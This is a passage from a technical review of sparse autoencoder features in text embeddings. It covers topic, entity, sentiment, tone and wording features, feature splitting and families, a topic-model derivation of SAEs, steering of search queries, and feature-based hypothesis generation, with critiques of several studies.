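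This is good evidence that the labels describe what these directions do to search results, and it counts against the view that features mark themes but can't be used for steering. However, the researchers used only features with label scores above 0.9, so the evidence applies only to the best features. They also raised features to random values of up to 5, while the average active feature in their three main dictionaries has an activation between 0.05 and 0.13. Much of that range is far above the values real abstracts produce, although comparing edits at equal distances limits the effect of the most extreme ones.

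Rewriting may also be an easy baseline to beat on this measure. A good rewrite should move the query away from the original when the user wants something different, and O'Neill and colleagues note that a lower similarity is not necessarily bad. The judge identified which feature had changed but did not assess whether the new results were more useful. Comparing the SAE's directions with others, such as the difference between the average embeddings of papers that fit a label and papers that do not, would show whether the SAE itself contributes anything. Both the queries and the papers came from two scientific fields, where most features are topics, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether features for tone or grammar can steer a search.

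## Topic features: law, cell biology and astrophysics

Lee's gallery lists features for legal concepts, cell biology and astrophysics under "topic". A feature represents a topic only if it is active on texts that share a subject but few words. If it needs "court" or "plaintiff" to be present, a word list could do the same job. For example, a sentence about a tenant's deposit and one about a murder trial both concern the law but may have no nouns in common.

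O'Neill and colleagues published one feature that seems to track a shared idea and another that may track only a shared word. The first, "Periodicity in astronomical data", has a label score above 0.99. Of the three abstracts that activate it most, one concerns radioactive decay rates from a German measurement institute, one the flickering of distant galaxies, and one the timing of X-rays from a bursting star. The titles share only words like "of", but all three papers analyze how a signal varies over time. The second, "Gibbs Sampling and Variants", is named after a statistical method and scores equally high. All three of its top titles contain the name "Gibbs", but only one paper is about Gibbs sampling. Another concerns a learning method called the Gibbs algorithm, and the third uses Gibbs distributions to shrink neural networks. These methods are related, so the feature may represent a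 group of ideas, but it could just as well be responding to the surname.

### From one Christianity feature to several

The number of features for a topic depends on the size of the dictionary. In the dictionary for his smallest model, Lee found one feature for Christian themes, active on references to God, the Bible and Jesus, and another for institutions such as the Catholic Church. The second-smallest model had separate features for mentions of "God" and for sin and salvation. The third had one for Bible verses and one for salvation and resurrection. The largest had features for apocalyptic themes and for interpreting verses, and separate ones for verses with and without their numbers.

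In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad feature when the dictionary grows. This can lower the training loss. Suppose Bible verses have the embedding (1, 0.5) and sentences about churches have (1, −0.5). A single Christianity feature with the direction (1, 0) reconstructs both as (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 each. Two narrower features, one for each kind of sentence, reconstruct both exactly, and each sentence still needs only one active feature. A larger dictionary has room for the second feature, so training tends to add it.

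Lee's comparison does not isolate this effect because he used larger dictionaries for larger models, from about 4,000 entries for the smallest model to about 16,000 for the largest. The larger models may simply represent Christianity in more detail.

O'Neill and colleagues varied the SAE but not the embedding model. For each feature in a larger dictionary, they found the feature in a smaller one with the most similar direction. Some features did not split into narrower ones as the dictionary grew. For example, "O-type stars and their properties", about a class of very hot stars, appears once in each of their three main dictionaries, with cosine similarities above 0.98 between the versions. Periodicity does split, since all three dictionaries have a broad feature for it and the largest adds narrower ones, such as "Quasiperiodic oscillations in blazars", about galaxies with a jet pointing towards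 Earth.

This lookup always returns a nearest match, even when no feature has split. For two features in the largest dictionary, "Lemaitre-Tolman-Bondi Models", about a type of expanding universe, and "Lyman Break Galaxies", about very distant galaxies, the closest match in the smaller dictionaries was "Luminous Blue Variables", a class of unstable stars. The three subjects have little to do with one another, but astronomers abbreviate them as LTB, LBG and LBV, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the similar acronyms caused the matches.

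Splitting also doesn't form a neat tree. When every text had 16 active features, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 features in the smallest dictionary had near-identical counterparts in both larger ones. That number dropped sharply with more active features per text. O'Neill and colleagues also traced features from the smallest dictionary to the largest, both directly and through the middle one. Except for unchanged features, the two routes usually led to sets with little to moderate overlap. The number of Christianity features in a dictionary therefore depends on the dictionary's size and doesn't show how many distinctions the embedding makes about Christianity.

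### Parents and children in one dictionary

A single dictionary can also contain a broad feature alongside narrower ones. O'Neill and colleagues call such a group a feature family and identify it by checking which features are active on the same texts. They consider only features whose labels score at least 0.8.

The table below illustrates the method with four invented features. Each cell gives the share of the row feature's texts on which the column feature is also active.

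| Feature | Texts | Legal terms | Contracts | Criminal trials | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | 1,000 | – | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Contracts | 200 | 0.90 | – | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Criminal trials | 150 | 0.80 | 0.04 | – | 0.01 |
| Patents | 100 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 | – |

The method first discards shares below 0.1, which removes the links between criminal trials and the other two narrow features. It then keeps the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop, which make up a maximum spanning tree. With the larger of the two shares as each pair's weight, the tree links legal terms to contracts (0.90), patents (0.90) and criminal trials (0.80). The link between contracts and patents (0.30) would form a loop, so the method drops it. Finally, it points each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, which makes "legal terms" the parent and the others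 its children.

O'Neill and colleagues then remove the parents and repeat the process, for three rounds in total. In the example, the second round would find a small family of contracts and patents, perhaps because of licensing agreements. The researchers keep only one of any two families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

The families typically had five to seven members. GPT-4o wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate a member. The typical score was between 0.70 and 0.76 in astrophysics and between 0.59 and 0.71 in machine learning. The astrophysics score is clearly below the scores for individual features, so one description loses some of what the separate labels convey. Depending on the dictionary, 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family whose description scored well.

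In a true hierarchy, children should often occur with their parent but seldom with one another. In the example, the parent shares an average of 130 texts with each child, while two children share about 12, a ratio of 10.5. The typical ratio was between 7 and 12 in the astrophysics dictionaries but between 1.2 and 3.5 in machine learning. At 1.2, the children occur together almost as often as with their parent, which looks more like a cluster of related topics than a hierarchy.

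The method also favors very common features as parents. A feature active on 20% of all texts will, by chance, be active on about 20% of any unrelated feature's texts, which is above the threshold of 0.1. Comparing each share with the share expected by chance would remove such links.

Real families can also go undetected. For example, the "legal terms" feature might stop being active on contracts because the contracts feature had taken them over, a failure called feature absorption. The two features would then share almost no texts, and the link between them would disappear. In the abstract of a workshop version, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, the researchers only "suggest the existence" of feature families, which seems appropriately cautious, especially for machine learning.

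### Deriving an SAE from a topic model

Long before SAEs, researchers used topic models to find themes in document collections. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mix of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. To generate a word, the model picks a topic according to the document's mix and then picks a word from that topic. Fitting the model means working backwards from the words to the topics that most likely produced them.

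Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that an SAE does the same for embeddings. They replace LDA's words with small vectors, so that a document's embedding comes about as follows:

1. The document gets a mix of topics, such as 75% law and 25% French.
2. For each of many contributions, the model picks a topic from the mix, a vector close to that topic's direction and a random strength.
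3. The embedding is the sum of all these contributions plus random noise.

They then make three simplifying assumptions. The contributions are very many and very small, each one points exactly along its topic's direction, and the total strengths of different topics are independent of one another once the mix is fixed. If a is the list of total strengths and the columns of D are the topic directions, the embedding is:

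x = Da + noise

This is the SAE's decoder without its offset. To find the topics of a given document, one looks for the most probable strengths a, which are those that minimize:

‖x − Da‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and β controls how quickly probability falls as a topic's strength increases. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the standard SAE loss with λ = 2σ²β. The squared error comes from the noise, and the L1 penalty comes from the assumption that strong topics are rarer than weak ones. For top-k SAEs, Girrbach and Akata replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active topics and treat the encoder's choice as an approximation to the most probable answer.

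One step in the derivation is not rigorous. Combining the many contributions into one strength per topic requires a constant κ to be large, where κ grows with the number and size of the contributions. But the L1 penalty appears only when κ = 1. The same penalty follows more directly from assuming that each topic's strength has an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most likely. The result probably holds, but it depends less on LDA than the derivation suggests.

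More importantly, these equations don't require the directions to be themes. A direction for French or for question marks would fit them equally well. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that document embeddings also encode sentiment, length and style, and that an SAE may pick these up along with topics. Feature families are also a problem for the third assumption, because a parent feature that is active on 90% of a child's texts is hardly independent of it. The derivation shows that an SAE can be read as a topic model, but not that any particular feature is a topic.

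They tested whether the features make good topics by training SAEs on embeddings of newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. For each feature they learned a list of typical words, then merged features with similar words into 50 to 500 topics. A language model tried to spot an odd word hidden among five from the same topic, where guessing would succeed 17% of the time. It also rated, from 0 to 100, how well each topic's top words belonged together. The table compares the SAE topics with the best result from any of eight other topic models.

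| Number of topics | Odd word found: SAE | Odd word found: best other | Rating: SAE | Rating: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 45% | 77 | 70 |
| 200 | 47% | 38% | 76 | 68 |
| 500 | 40% | 32% | 71 | 60 |

The SAE topics are clearly more coherent, but part of the difference may come from the merging step. This step groups features whose words have similar meanings, and the tests give higher scores to lists of such words.

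In another test, a language model judged whether topics were relevant to the documents in which they were active. It judged only 38% of the SAE's active topics relevant, compared with 29% for the best of the other models. Some of the rest may be real themes that are too broad or too weak to notice. Either way, readers can't assume that every active feature of a text corresponds to something the text is about.

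### Steering with themes

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are "thematic components rather than steerable directions". The second half of this claim does not follow from their model, whose equations imply that raising a topic's strength by δ moves the expected embedding by δ times the topic's direction. This is exactly Lee's addition edit. They base their case against steering on failures that other researchers reported in language models, and their own experiments measure only topic quality.

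Lee's edits show that a single topic feature can steer his decoder. When he set the baking feature to 2.0, the passage about software for clearer thinkers became one about ice cream, sweets and "delicious smoothies". Raising the features for baking, ships and historical analysis together produced a sentence that combined shipwrecks, cake decorations and vanilla. But little of the original subject survived, so the edits are stronger evidence that a topic feature can add a theme than that it can leave the rest of a passage unchanged.

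Researchers can also use topics to steer a language model. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, built topics from token-level features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They counted how often each feature was strongly active in a document and ran LDA and two other topic models on these counts. To steer towards a topic, they added up the directions of its features, weighted by importance, and used the sum to change the model's internal vectors during text generation.

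One topic, from a collection of bills in the US Congress, combined features for immigration status, government regulation and labor conditions. When this topic was switched on, the model responded to the prompt "A text about" with a definition of a temporary resident. The results depended heavily on the strength of the edit. For a sports topic, the model wrote about a place and its customs at strength 10, about the coronavirus at strength 20, and about basketball only at strength 30 and above. These examples show that a theme and a steerable direction can be the same thing. Zheng and colleagues steered with whole groups of features, so their results are consistent with the view that single features in language models are hard to steer with.

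Shin and Kim applied the idea to search. They encoded a query with their SAE, set one topic feature to zero, decoded the result and searched the Wikipedia sentences again. They describe four cases.

| Query | Feature switched off | Results before | Results after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery | Industrial Safety | Safety in equipment repair and on a work site | New rules on drivers' rest breaks; permits for film crews |
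| A record for the longest jump, broken at the Olympic trials | Jumping Activities | Long jump, triple jump and ski jumping | Records in running and swimming, and one long jumper |
| Bridge construction delayed by new safety requirements | Bridge Infrastructure | Mostly bridges and delayed projects | Delays and new standards in construction generally |
| A government policy shift on carbon tax credits | Climate Change Awareness | Carbon taxes and carbon markets | Policy changes in general, and an environmental tax |

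In the first case, the sentence that had ranked first fell to ninth place. The changes all go in the direction that the labels predict, but they are less clean than Shin and Kim's description of "surgical" intervention suggests. A sentence about a long jumper rose from fourth place to third after "Jumping Activities" was removed, probably because other features of the query still pointed towards athletics records. The sentence about film permits has nothing to do with either safety or heavy machinery, so the edit seems to have weakened more than one part of the query.

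The comparison also lacks a control. Shin and Kim replaced the query with a reconstruction from its remaining features and did not add back the part that the SAE had missed. Some of the new results may come from this loss of detail, in which case they would have appeared with any feature switched off, or with none. Repeating each search with the unedited reconstruction, and again with a different active feature set to zero, would settle this. Until then, O'Neill and colleagues' test on 100 queries is stronger evidence that topic features can steer a search than these four cases are.

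The dispute matters less for text embeddings than for language models, because no later layers can counteract an edit before the search engine compares the vectors. It is still uncertain whether switching off the "Bridge Infrastructure" feature lowers the scores of documents about bridges in particular.

### Law, legal vocabulary or a single source

A feature labeled "legal concepts and terminology" could track at least three things: the subject of law, the words lawyers use, or the style of one source, such as a collection of court opinions. All three occur together in most legal text, so we can't tell which one the feature tracks from its top examples or an ordinary label score, but we can by testing it on sentences where they occur separately.

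| Test sentence | Tracks law | Tracks vocabulary | Tracks court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He must return her deposit, because they agreed on it in writing." | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| "The jury is still out on oat milk, but critics promise a verdict." | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| "At about 9 p.m. the truck left the road and struck a fence." (from the facts of a case) | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

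Lee did not report a test like this for his legal feature, though there is some reason to want one. His corpus is a sample of the Pile, a public text collection whose sources include court opinions, biomedical papers and physics preprints. His features for law, cell biology and astrophysics each correspond roughly to one of these sources.

Zheng and colleagues compared topics built from SAE features with topics that LDA found from word counts. In the congressional bills, more than 70% of the feature-based topics were prominent in much the same documents as a word-based topic (a correlation of at least 0.5), compared with almost none in short Reddit comments and in poems. This suggests that legal subjects and legal words go together closely in the bills, so legislation is a poor corpus for testing whether a feature represents a legal subject or only its vocabulary.

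The best evidence for the influence of a single source comes from *Beyond Top Words* (Joh and Yu, 2026). Joh and Yu trained SAEs on document embeddings of newsgroup posts, research abstracts and Reuters news stories, and looked for features that were closely tied to a topic but had labels scoring below 0.8. Among the research abstracts, 88% of these features had labels describing a subject. In the Reuters stories only 6% did, while 71% had labels about format, style or numbers. Reuters reports on company earnings and commodity prices follow fixed conventions, so a feature that detects those conventions would identify the reports nearly as well as one that detects their subject. The shares are rough, because Joh and Yu sorted the features by keywords in labels that had already scored below the threshold.

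They also found that features without good labels can carry topic information. In a dictionary of 2,048 features for the newsgroup posts, raising the number of active features per post from 8 to 32 cut the share of features with labels scoring at least 0.8 from 35% to 14%. But LDA's accuracy score for recovering the newsgroups from the features rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Restricting LDA to the well-labeled features generally made it worse. A list of clean topic labels can therefore leave out much of what the embedding contains about a text's subject.

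Finding the same feature in dictionaries trained on different corpora is evidence that it isn't an artifact of one corpus. O'Neill and colleagues' astrophysics dictionary has a family of eight machine learning features, including "Transformers", "Gaussian Processes" and "Regression analysis". They matched each one to the closest feature in a separate dictionary trained on machine learning papers. The average cosine was 0.59, compared with about 0.1 for the best match to a random direction. When they replaced the labels of the astrophysics features with those of their matches, the label scores fell by only 0.07 on average, so these features seem to represent the same subjects in both fields. However, the two matched features for automation had the highest cosine, 0.9, but swapping their labels lowered the score by 0.47, which shows that the labels need checking as well as the directions.

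### The Ramones, Ajax and Rosetta

Shin and Kim's topics include "Disaster Impact", "Rhyme Scheme" and "Critical Reception of Media", the last of which concerns opinions as much as a subject. Their dictionary also has features for entities (particular people, groups or things), such as the punk band the Ramones.

An entity usually appears under the same name each time, while the things a topic covers need not share a name. This makes entity features easier to label than topic features, but it also makes it harder to tell what they represent. All three published sentences for the Ramones feature contain the word "Ramones", so the feature might represent the band or the word. If it represents the band, it should also be active on sentences about the band's singer or first concert that don't include the name. If it represents the word, it should be active on sentences about an unrelated family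 called Ramones.

Two other features show that a name can matter more than what it refers to. One is active on sentences about a Dutch football club, a British warship and a Greek hero, all named Ajax. Shin and Kim rightly describe it as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The other is labelled "Rosetta & Rose Entities", and its top sentences include one about translation software named Rosetta and one about a pupil at Rosemont Elementary. These two names share only their first four letters.

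Entity features may also depend on very few documents. Shin and Kim's corpus consists of Wikipedia articles that editors rated as good or featured. Their median feature is active on about 38 sentences, and one long article about a band could supply them all. A feature that is active mainly on that article might respond to its other recurring content, such as album titles and chart positions, as much as to the band itself.

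These differences change the effect of switching a feature off. Removing "Bridge Infrastructure" from a query should lower the ranking of sentences about all bridges, whatever their names. Removing the Ajax feature from a query about the warship might work well for finding other ships. But a user could not use this feature to exclude the football club and keep the warship, because both depend on the same direction.

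## Sentiment and tone features

Topic features represent what a text is about, but not how its writer feels about it. Two reviews can discuss the same album in similar words even when only one recommends it. An embedding that separates them has to represent something about the writer's attitude or manner.

Valence is how positive or negative a text is. "The soup was good" and "The soup was bad" differ in valence. Emotional intensity is how strong the expressed emotion is, so "The soup was an absolute disgrace" is more intense than "The soup was bad". Psychologists study a similar property called arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Tone, or register, is the manner of the writing, such as formal, humorous or sarcastic. In the sarcastic "Cold soup again, how lovely", the positive word "lovely" is part of the complaint.

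A text can also mention an emotion without expressing it. "The minister was furious" reports anger in a neutral tone, while "How dare they!" expresses anger without naming it. A feature labeled "anger" could respond to either kind of text.

Lee's feature "High intensity/emotionality" shows how hard it is to identify sentiment and tone features. It was among the strongest features for a calm sentence in his essay about which features "activate strongly" for a given text, so it may respond to words of degree, such as "strongly", rather than to emotion. Comparing its activation on "The valve closes extremely quickly" and "I can't stop crying" would help distinguish the two. The feature for humorous writing that O'Neill and colleagues found in research abstracts is one of the few examples of a tone feature from whole-text embeddings.

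### From one neuron to valence and arousal

Sentiment was one of the first properties researchers traced to a single place in a neural network. In 2017 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found one unit, the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and could make the network write either kind by setting the unit's value. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues found that language models represent sentiment along a single direction, and that a model lost much of its ability to classify film reviews when they removed this direction.

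Later work supports a valence direction but finds less evidence of an arousal direction. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compares a language model's vectors for 44,728 English words with human ratings of them. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the model's arousal direction accounts for about 5% of the variation in the arousal ratings. According to the paper, the arousal correlation is lower because arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not supply.

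*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tests valence and arousal together by comparing a model's arrangement of emotions with a map based on human ratings. The arrangements matched significantly in 36 of 42 layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B. A good match on valence could explain much of this result. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the arousal signal depended strongly on which model wrote the stories used to find it. Gemma's stories gave a stronger signal in both models tested, probably because they varied more in intensity.

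The choice of method matters for valence too, since two reasonable methods can produce nearly unrelated directions. The usual method contrasts positive sentences with negative ones, but *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) argues that this mixes valence with arousal. If the negative examples are mostly angry and the positive ones mostly content, for instance, the direction will also run from excited to calm. The paper instead averages the vectors of about 50 short passages for each of nine emotions and takes the direction along which the nine averages differ most. This direction is almost at right angles to those that an established contrast method gives for the same concepts, with an average absolute cosine of 0.038.

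SAE features in language models show a similar structure. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) takes token-level features of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 for thousands of emotion words and compresses them into three dimensions, all of which correlate with human ratings of valence and arousal. However, the compression method used each word's emotion category, so part of this structure may come from the categories rather than the features.

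### What "Critical Reception of Media" marks

These studies all look inside language models. In a text embedding, the feature "Critical Reception of Media", which Shin and Kim file under topics, most likely marks the act of reviewing rather than approval. It is active on its two published sentences, one about a film that receives some positive feedback despite overwhelmingly negative reviews and one about an album whose reception is positive.

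Two sentences are little evidence, and both contain the word "positive". A second feature, "Music Critical Reception", makes the same reading more plausible. Its three published sentences report positive reviews, generally favorable reviews, and mixed reviews in which critics both praised and criticized a song's use of a sample. But none reports plainly bad reviews.

Sentences that vary the verdict and the activity separately would settle the matter:

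| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Review | "Critics praised the album." | "Critics panned the album." |
| Not a review | "The farmers welcomed the rain." | "The farmers cursed the rain." |

A feature for reviewing should be active for both reviews in the top row, and a feature for approval should be active for both positive texts in the left column. A feature for good reviews alone should be active only in the top left cell. The sizes of the activations also matter. If they were 0.9 and 0.8 in the top row and zero in the bottom row, reviewing would raise the activation by 0.85 on average and a positive verdict would raise it by only 0.05. To check whether a feature responds to the word "positive" itself, one could add the sentence "Her blood test came back positive."

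Shin and Kim's labeling method could also miss features for tone. Their prompt gives GPT-4o mini categories for topics, entities, grammar and pragmatics, along with "polysemantic" and "noise", but none for sentiment or tone. It also tells the model to reject a feature if its sentences cover unrelated topics and have no common thread. Sarcastic sentences about football, taxes and a wedding have a common thread, but a labeler could easily overlook it. The prompt asks the model to include emotional tone in its description, but only for features that pass this check. Their examples are therefore weak evidence of whether E5 represents tone, especially since well-edited Wikipedia articles contain little sarcasm or enthusiasm.

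The corpus probably also explains why the feature marks reviewing. Few Wikipedia sentences report reviews, so a feature for reviewing helps reconstruct those that do. In a corpus of only reviews, the SAE's constant offset can represent what the reviews share, so the features can represent how they differ, including whether the reviewer was pleased.

### Features that predict clicks and star ratings

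Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, trained an SAE on a corpus of this kind, 200,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp. They also trained SAEs on US Congress speeches and on headlines from Upworthy, a site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. They used the same OpenAI embedding model as O'Neill and colleagues, but smaller dictionaries of 1,024 features for Yelp, 4,096 for Congress and 288 for the headlines.

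Their aim was to find properties of a text that predict an outcome: a review's star rating, a speaker's party or which of two headlines got more clicks. After training the SAE, they proceeded in three steps:

1. They predicted the outcome from the activations with a regression that penalizes large coefficients, and raised the penalty until only 20 features remained.
2. GPT-4o compared ten texts that activated a feature strongly with ten that activated it weakly, and wrote a label for the difference. It did this three times, and the researchers kept the label that best separated strong from weak activations.
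3. GPT-4o mini read new texts and recorded which labels fit each one. A second regression tested which of the 20 labels still predicted the outcome.

The last step tests the labels, not the activations, so a feature can predict the outcome well and still fail because of a poor label. Movva and colleagues derive a limit on this loss. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property. Then:

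S(label) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the feature or without the label)

Precision has the same meaning as before, and recall is the share of active texts that fit the label. Suppose a feature has S = 0.30, precision and recall are both at least 0.9, and 95% of texts lack both the feature and the label's property. Then δ is at most 0.1/0.95 (about 0.11), so the label's S is at least 0.19. If precision falls to 0.6, δ is 0.42, and the formula no longer guarantees that the label's S is above zero.

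As the railway example showed, labels for rare features can have far lower precision than that. The check in step 2 would miss this because it uses only texts on which the feature is active. The inequality therefore explains why accurate labels matter, but the evidence that the method works comes from the test on new texts.

The table gives the number of labels, out of 20, that significantly predicted the outcome. The figures in brackets show how well all 20 predicted it together. For headlines and Congress, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. For Yelp, the figure is the share of variation in the ratings that the labels explain.

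| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 of 60 |

BERTopic groups embeddings into topics, NLParam trains a small network and has a language model name its units, and HypoGeniC asks a language model to propose properties from examples. On the speeches, the SAE method cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes, compared with $11 and almost ten hours for HypoGeniC.

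The results on headlines are the most relevant to tone. Both headlines in a pair advertise the same article, so a topic model like BERTopic can detect few differences between them, and only one of its 20 labels was significant. The SAE produced 15 significant labels from the same embeddings, which is good evidence that its features capture more than topics.

Headlines did better if they included "a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared", with an S of 0.16. Situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment had the same effect, while mentions of actions that benefit a community had the opposite effect (−0.16). This agrees with earlier studies based on word lists, which found that negative words raise clicks and positive words lower them. But most of these labels concern emotional content that a headline mentions, and a headline can report a senator's shock in a neutral tone.

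On Yelp, the features come closer to valence but mix it with other things:

| Label (shortened) | Difference in stars | Variation explained by this label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme enthusiasm or many exclamation points | +1.45 | 23% |
| Exclamation marks that convey positive sentiment | +1.41 | 23% |
| Mediocre or average food or experience | −1.84 | 31% |
| Dissatisfaction with service, staff or management | −2.25 | 61% |
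| Food poisoning or its symptoms | −2.32 | 2% |

The enthusiasm labels combine positive sentiment with high intensity and, in part, punctuation. The mediocrity label combines mild language with low ratings. Most of the negative labels name a specific cause for complaint, such as staff or hygiene. No significant label describes a generally good or bad opinion. HypoGeniC produced one such label, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which alone explained 67% of the variation.

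Movva and colleagues object that such a label restates the rating, which is a fair criticism if the goal is to learn why customers are unhappy. The label's absence from the SAE's list is more interesting as evidence about the embedding. Splitting general displeasure into specific complaints can help an SAE reconstruct the embedding, since a single feature for rude staff can capture both the topic and the negative sentiment. The embedding could therefore still contain a general valence direction even if the SAE has no separate feature for it.

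The wording of the label also matters. For one Yelp feature, the label "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while a vaguer label about the restaurant responding to a complaint explained almost none.

### When a tone feature stands in for something else

In the speeches, which date from 2005 to 2007, criticism of the administration's handling of the Iraq war was a strong sign of a Democratic speaker. Republicans then held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so Democrats had more reason to criticize the government. A feature for criticism might therefore indicate which party is out of power rather than a lasting trait of how Democrats speak.

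Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 reviews of a restaurant's delivery orders are sarcastic, compared with 10 of 100 reviews of meals eaten there. Every delivery review gives two stars and every dine-in review gives four. The sarcastic reviews then average 2.4 stars and the others 3.2, although sarcasm makes no difference within either group. A method for selecting features that predict ratings could therefore select sarcasm, even though delivery is the real cause of the lower ratings.

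Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, adapted the selection step to deal with this. One method subtracts each group's average from the activations and outcomes before selecting features, and gives rare groups more weight. In the example, every rating becomes zero after the subtraction, so sarcasm no longer predicts the rating. This method fails if a feature has opposite effects in different groups, as criticism of the government might before and after a change of president. For such cases, their other method lets a feature's effect differ between groups.

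Both methods were tested on summaries of congressional bills, arranged so that the true differences were known. When the group of interest was rare, the subtraction method's labels scored 0.73 for similarity to the true differences, compared with 0.39 for the original selection method. When the differences reversed over time, the other method scored 0.60 and the original scored 0.48.

On real speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons, experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses that only one of the two methods had found. Those from the subtraction method scored 3.1 out of 5, and those from the original method scored 2.5. This is weak evidence, because there were just five hypotheses from each method and two experts for each dataset. Xu and colleagues also warn that their methods correct only for the groups a researcher specifies, and that the results are still not causal claims.

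Researchers have to change a text's tone to find out what effects it has. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) used token-level SAE features to steer language models writing comments. Their main example is civility in public comments at Californian council meetings. They first looked for features that distinguish the two sides of each of three datasets, one of which contrasts civil and uncivil comments. Some of these features represented particular linguistic markers and others represented broader topics, so a civility measure built from them could partly measure subject matter.

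Steering a text usually changes more than the intended property, so Feldman and colleagues wanted to use the text's embedding to control for everything else in it. But a good embedding also shows whether a text was steered, which leaves no comparable steered and unsteered texts. They therefore remove the steered property from the embedding and control for what remains. In simulations where they knew the true effects, this gave much better estimates than controlling for the full embedding.

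Researchers can also use SAE features themselves as the controls. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) selected a small set of features to control for. This gave less biased estimates than other representations when the confounder was a yes-or-no property, but more realistic confounders made up of several labels remained difficult.

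### Thirteen tones for the same answers

Rewriting a text in another tone barely changes its subject, the most obvious confound. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 tones. For each tone, they calculated how much more often each token-level feature was active in the rewritten answers than in the originals. GPT-5 then scored the labels of the five features with the largest differences against the true tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one.

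The average was 0.80. For the casual tone, one of the top features was "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", an exact match. For the organized tone, a top feature concerned transitions between questions and answers in educational material, which is closer to layout and only indirectly related to tone. For the imaginative tone, a feature about groups gathering to tell stories received no credit. GPT-4o may have added storytelling scenes to make the answers imaginative, so the feature may have responded to this new content instead of the tone.

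The SAE's score on tone is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 reached 0.78 without an SAE when it read the original and rewritten answers and described the main difference in one sentence. Under the scoring prompt, GPT-5 also uses the closest match when it sees several descriptions, so the SAE probably had five chances per tone while the baseline had one. An example in the prompt counts the Korean language and "archaic and poetic diction" as related, which suggests that half marks were easy to get. Still, the SAE did better relative to GPT-5 on tone than on film genres, where the SAE scored 0.75 and GPT-5 scored 0.90.

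Jiang and colleagues also found sarcasm in ordinary chatbot answers. They compared LLaVA-Next, an image-and-text model, with Vicuna, the language model it was built on. LLaVA-Next's answers were dismissive or sarcastic about 5 percentage points more often, according to a language model that checked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave disingenuous or sarcastic agreement only 1.2 percentage points more often than the next model. A language model wrote these descriptions by summarizing groups of features, so they do not show that any single feature represents sarcasm.

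These features come from a text generator, so a search model's embeddings may retain less about tone than the features suggest. In a clustering test where the texts varied in topic, sentiment and style, ordinary embeddings grouped them by topic. Topic therefore affects the distances between embeddings more than sentiment or style does, but the embeddings may still encode tone. A more direct test would be to embed the 500 answers and their rewritten versions with a search model and check which whole-text features change.

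## Wording and rhetorical features: "Despite", "not X but Y" and first letters

The tone of a text often depends on a few words, so a feature that seems to track formality may only track words common in formal writing. Similarly, a feature that seems to track what a sentence does in an argument, such as conceding a point or introducing a quotation, may only track particular words. A writer can concede a point with "despite", with "although" or with no special word. A feature for concession should be active in all three cases, but a feature for the word "despite" should be active only in the first.

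### From a shared letter to a shared purpose

The table lists seven published features, ordered from surface form to function. The features for the letter L, "Despite" and "not…, but…" come from Lee's gallery, the critique feature comes from the astrophysics dictionary of O'Neill and colleagues, and the other three come from Shin and Kim. The right-hand column gives a simple text search that might find many of the same texts.

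| Feature | Nearest text search |
|---|---|
| Starts with the letter "L" | The first character is L |
| "Ajax" | The string "Ajax" |
| Phrase: "There is" | "There" close to a form of "be" |
| Beginning with "Despite", indicating contrast | The first word is "Despite" |
| "Not…, but…" | "Not" followed later by "but" |
| Quotations and Citations | A colon at the end |
| Critique or refutation of theories | Words such as "no" and "ruling out" |

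The title of Lee's essay, which begins with "Prism", strongly activated a feature for the letter P in Lee's model, Contra. Such a feature probably exists because Contra also has to turn the vector back into text, and the first letter helps the decoder choose the first word. First letters seem useless for comparing meanings, so a search model has less use for them. Shin and Kim describe 14 features from the search model E5, and none is for a first letter, but 14 is a tiny selection from 12,288.

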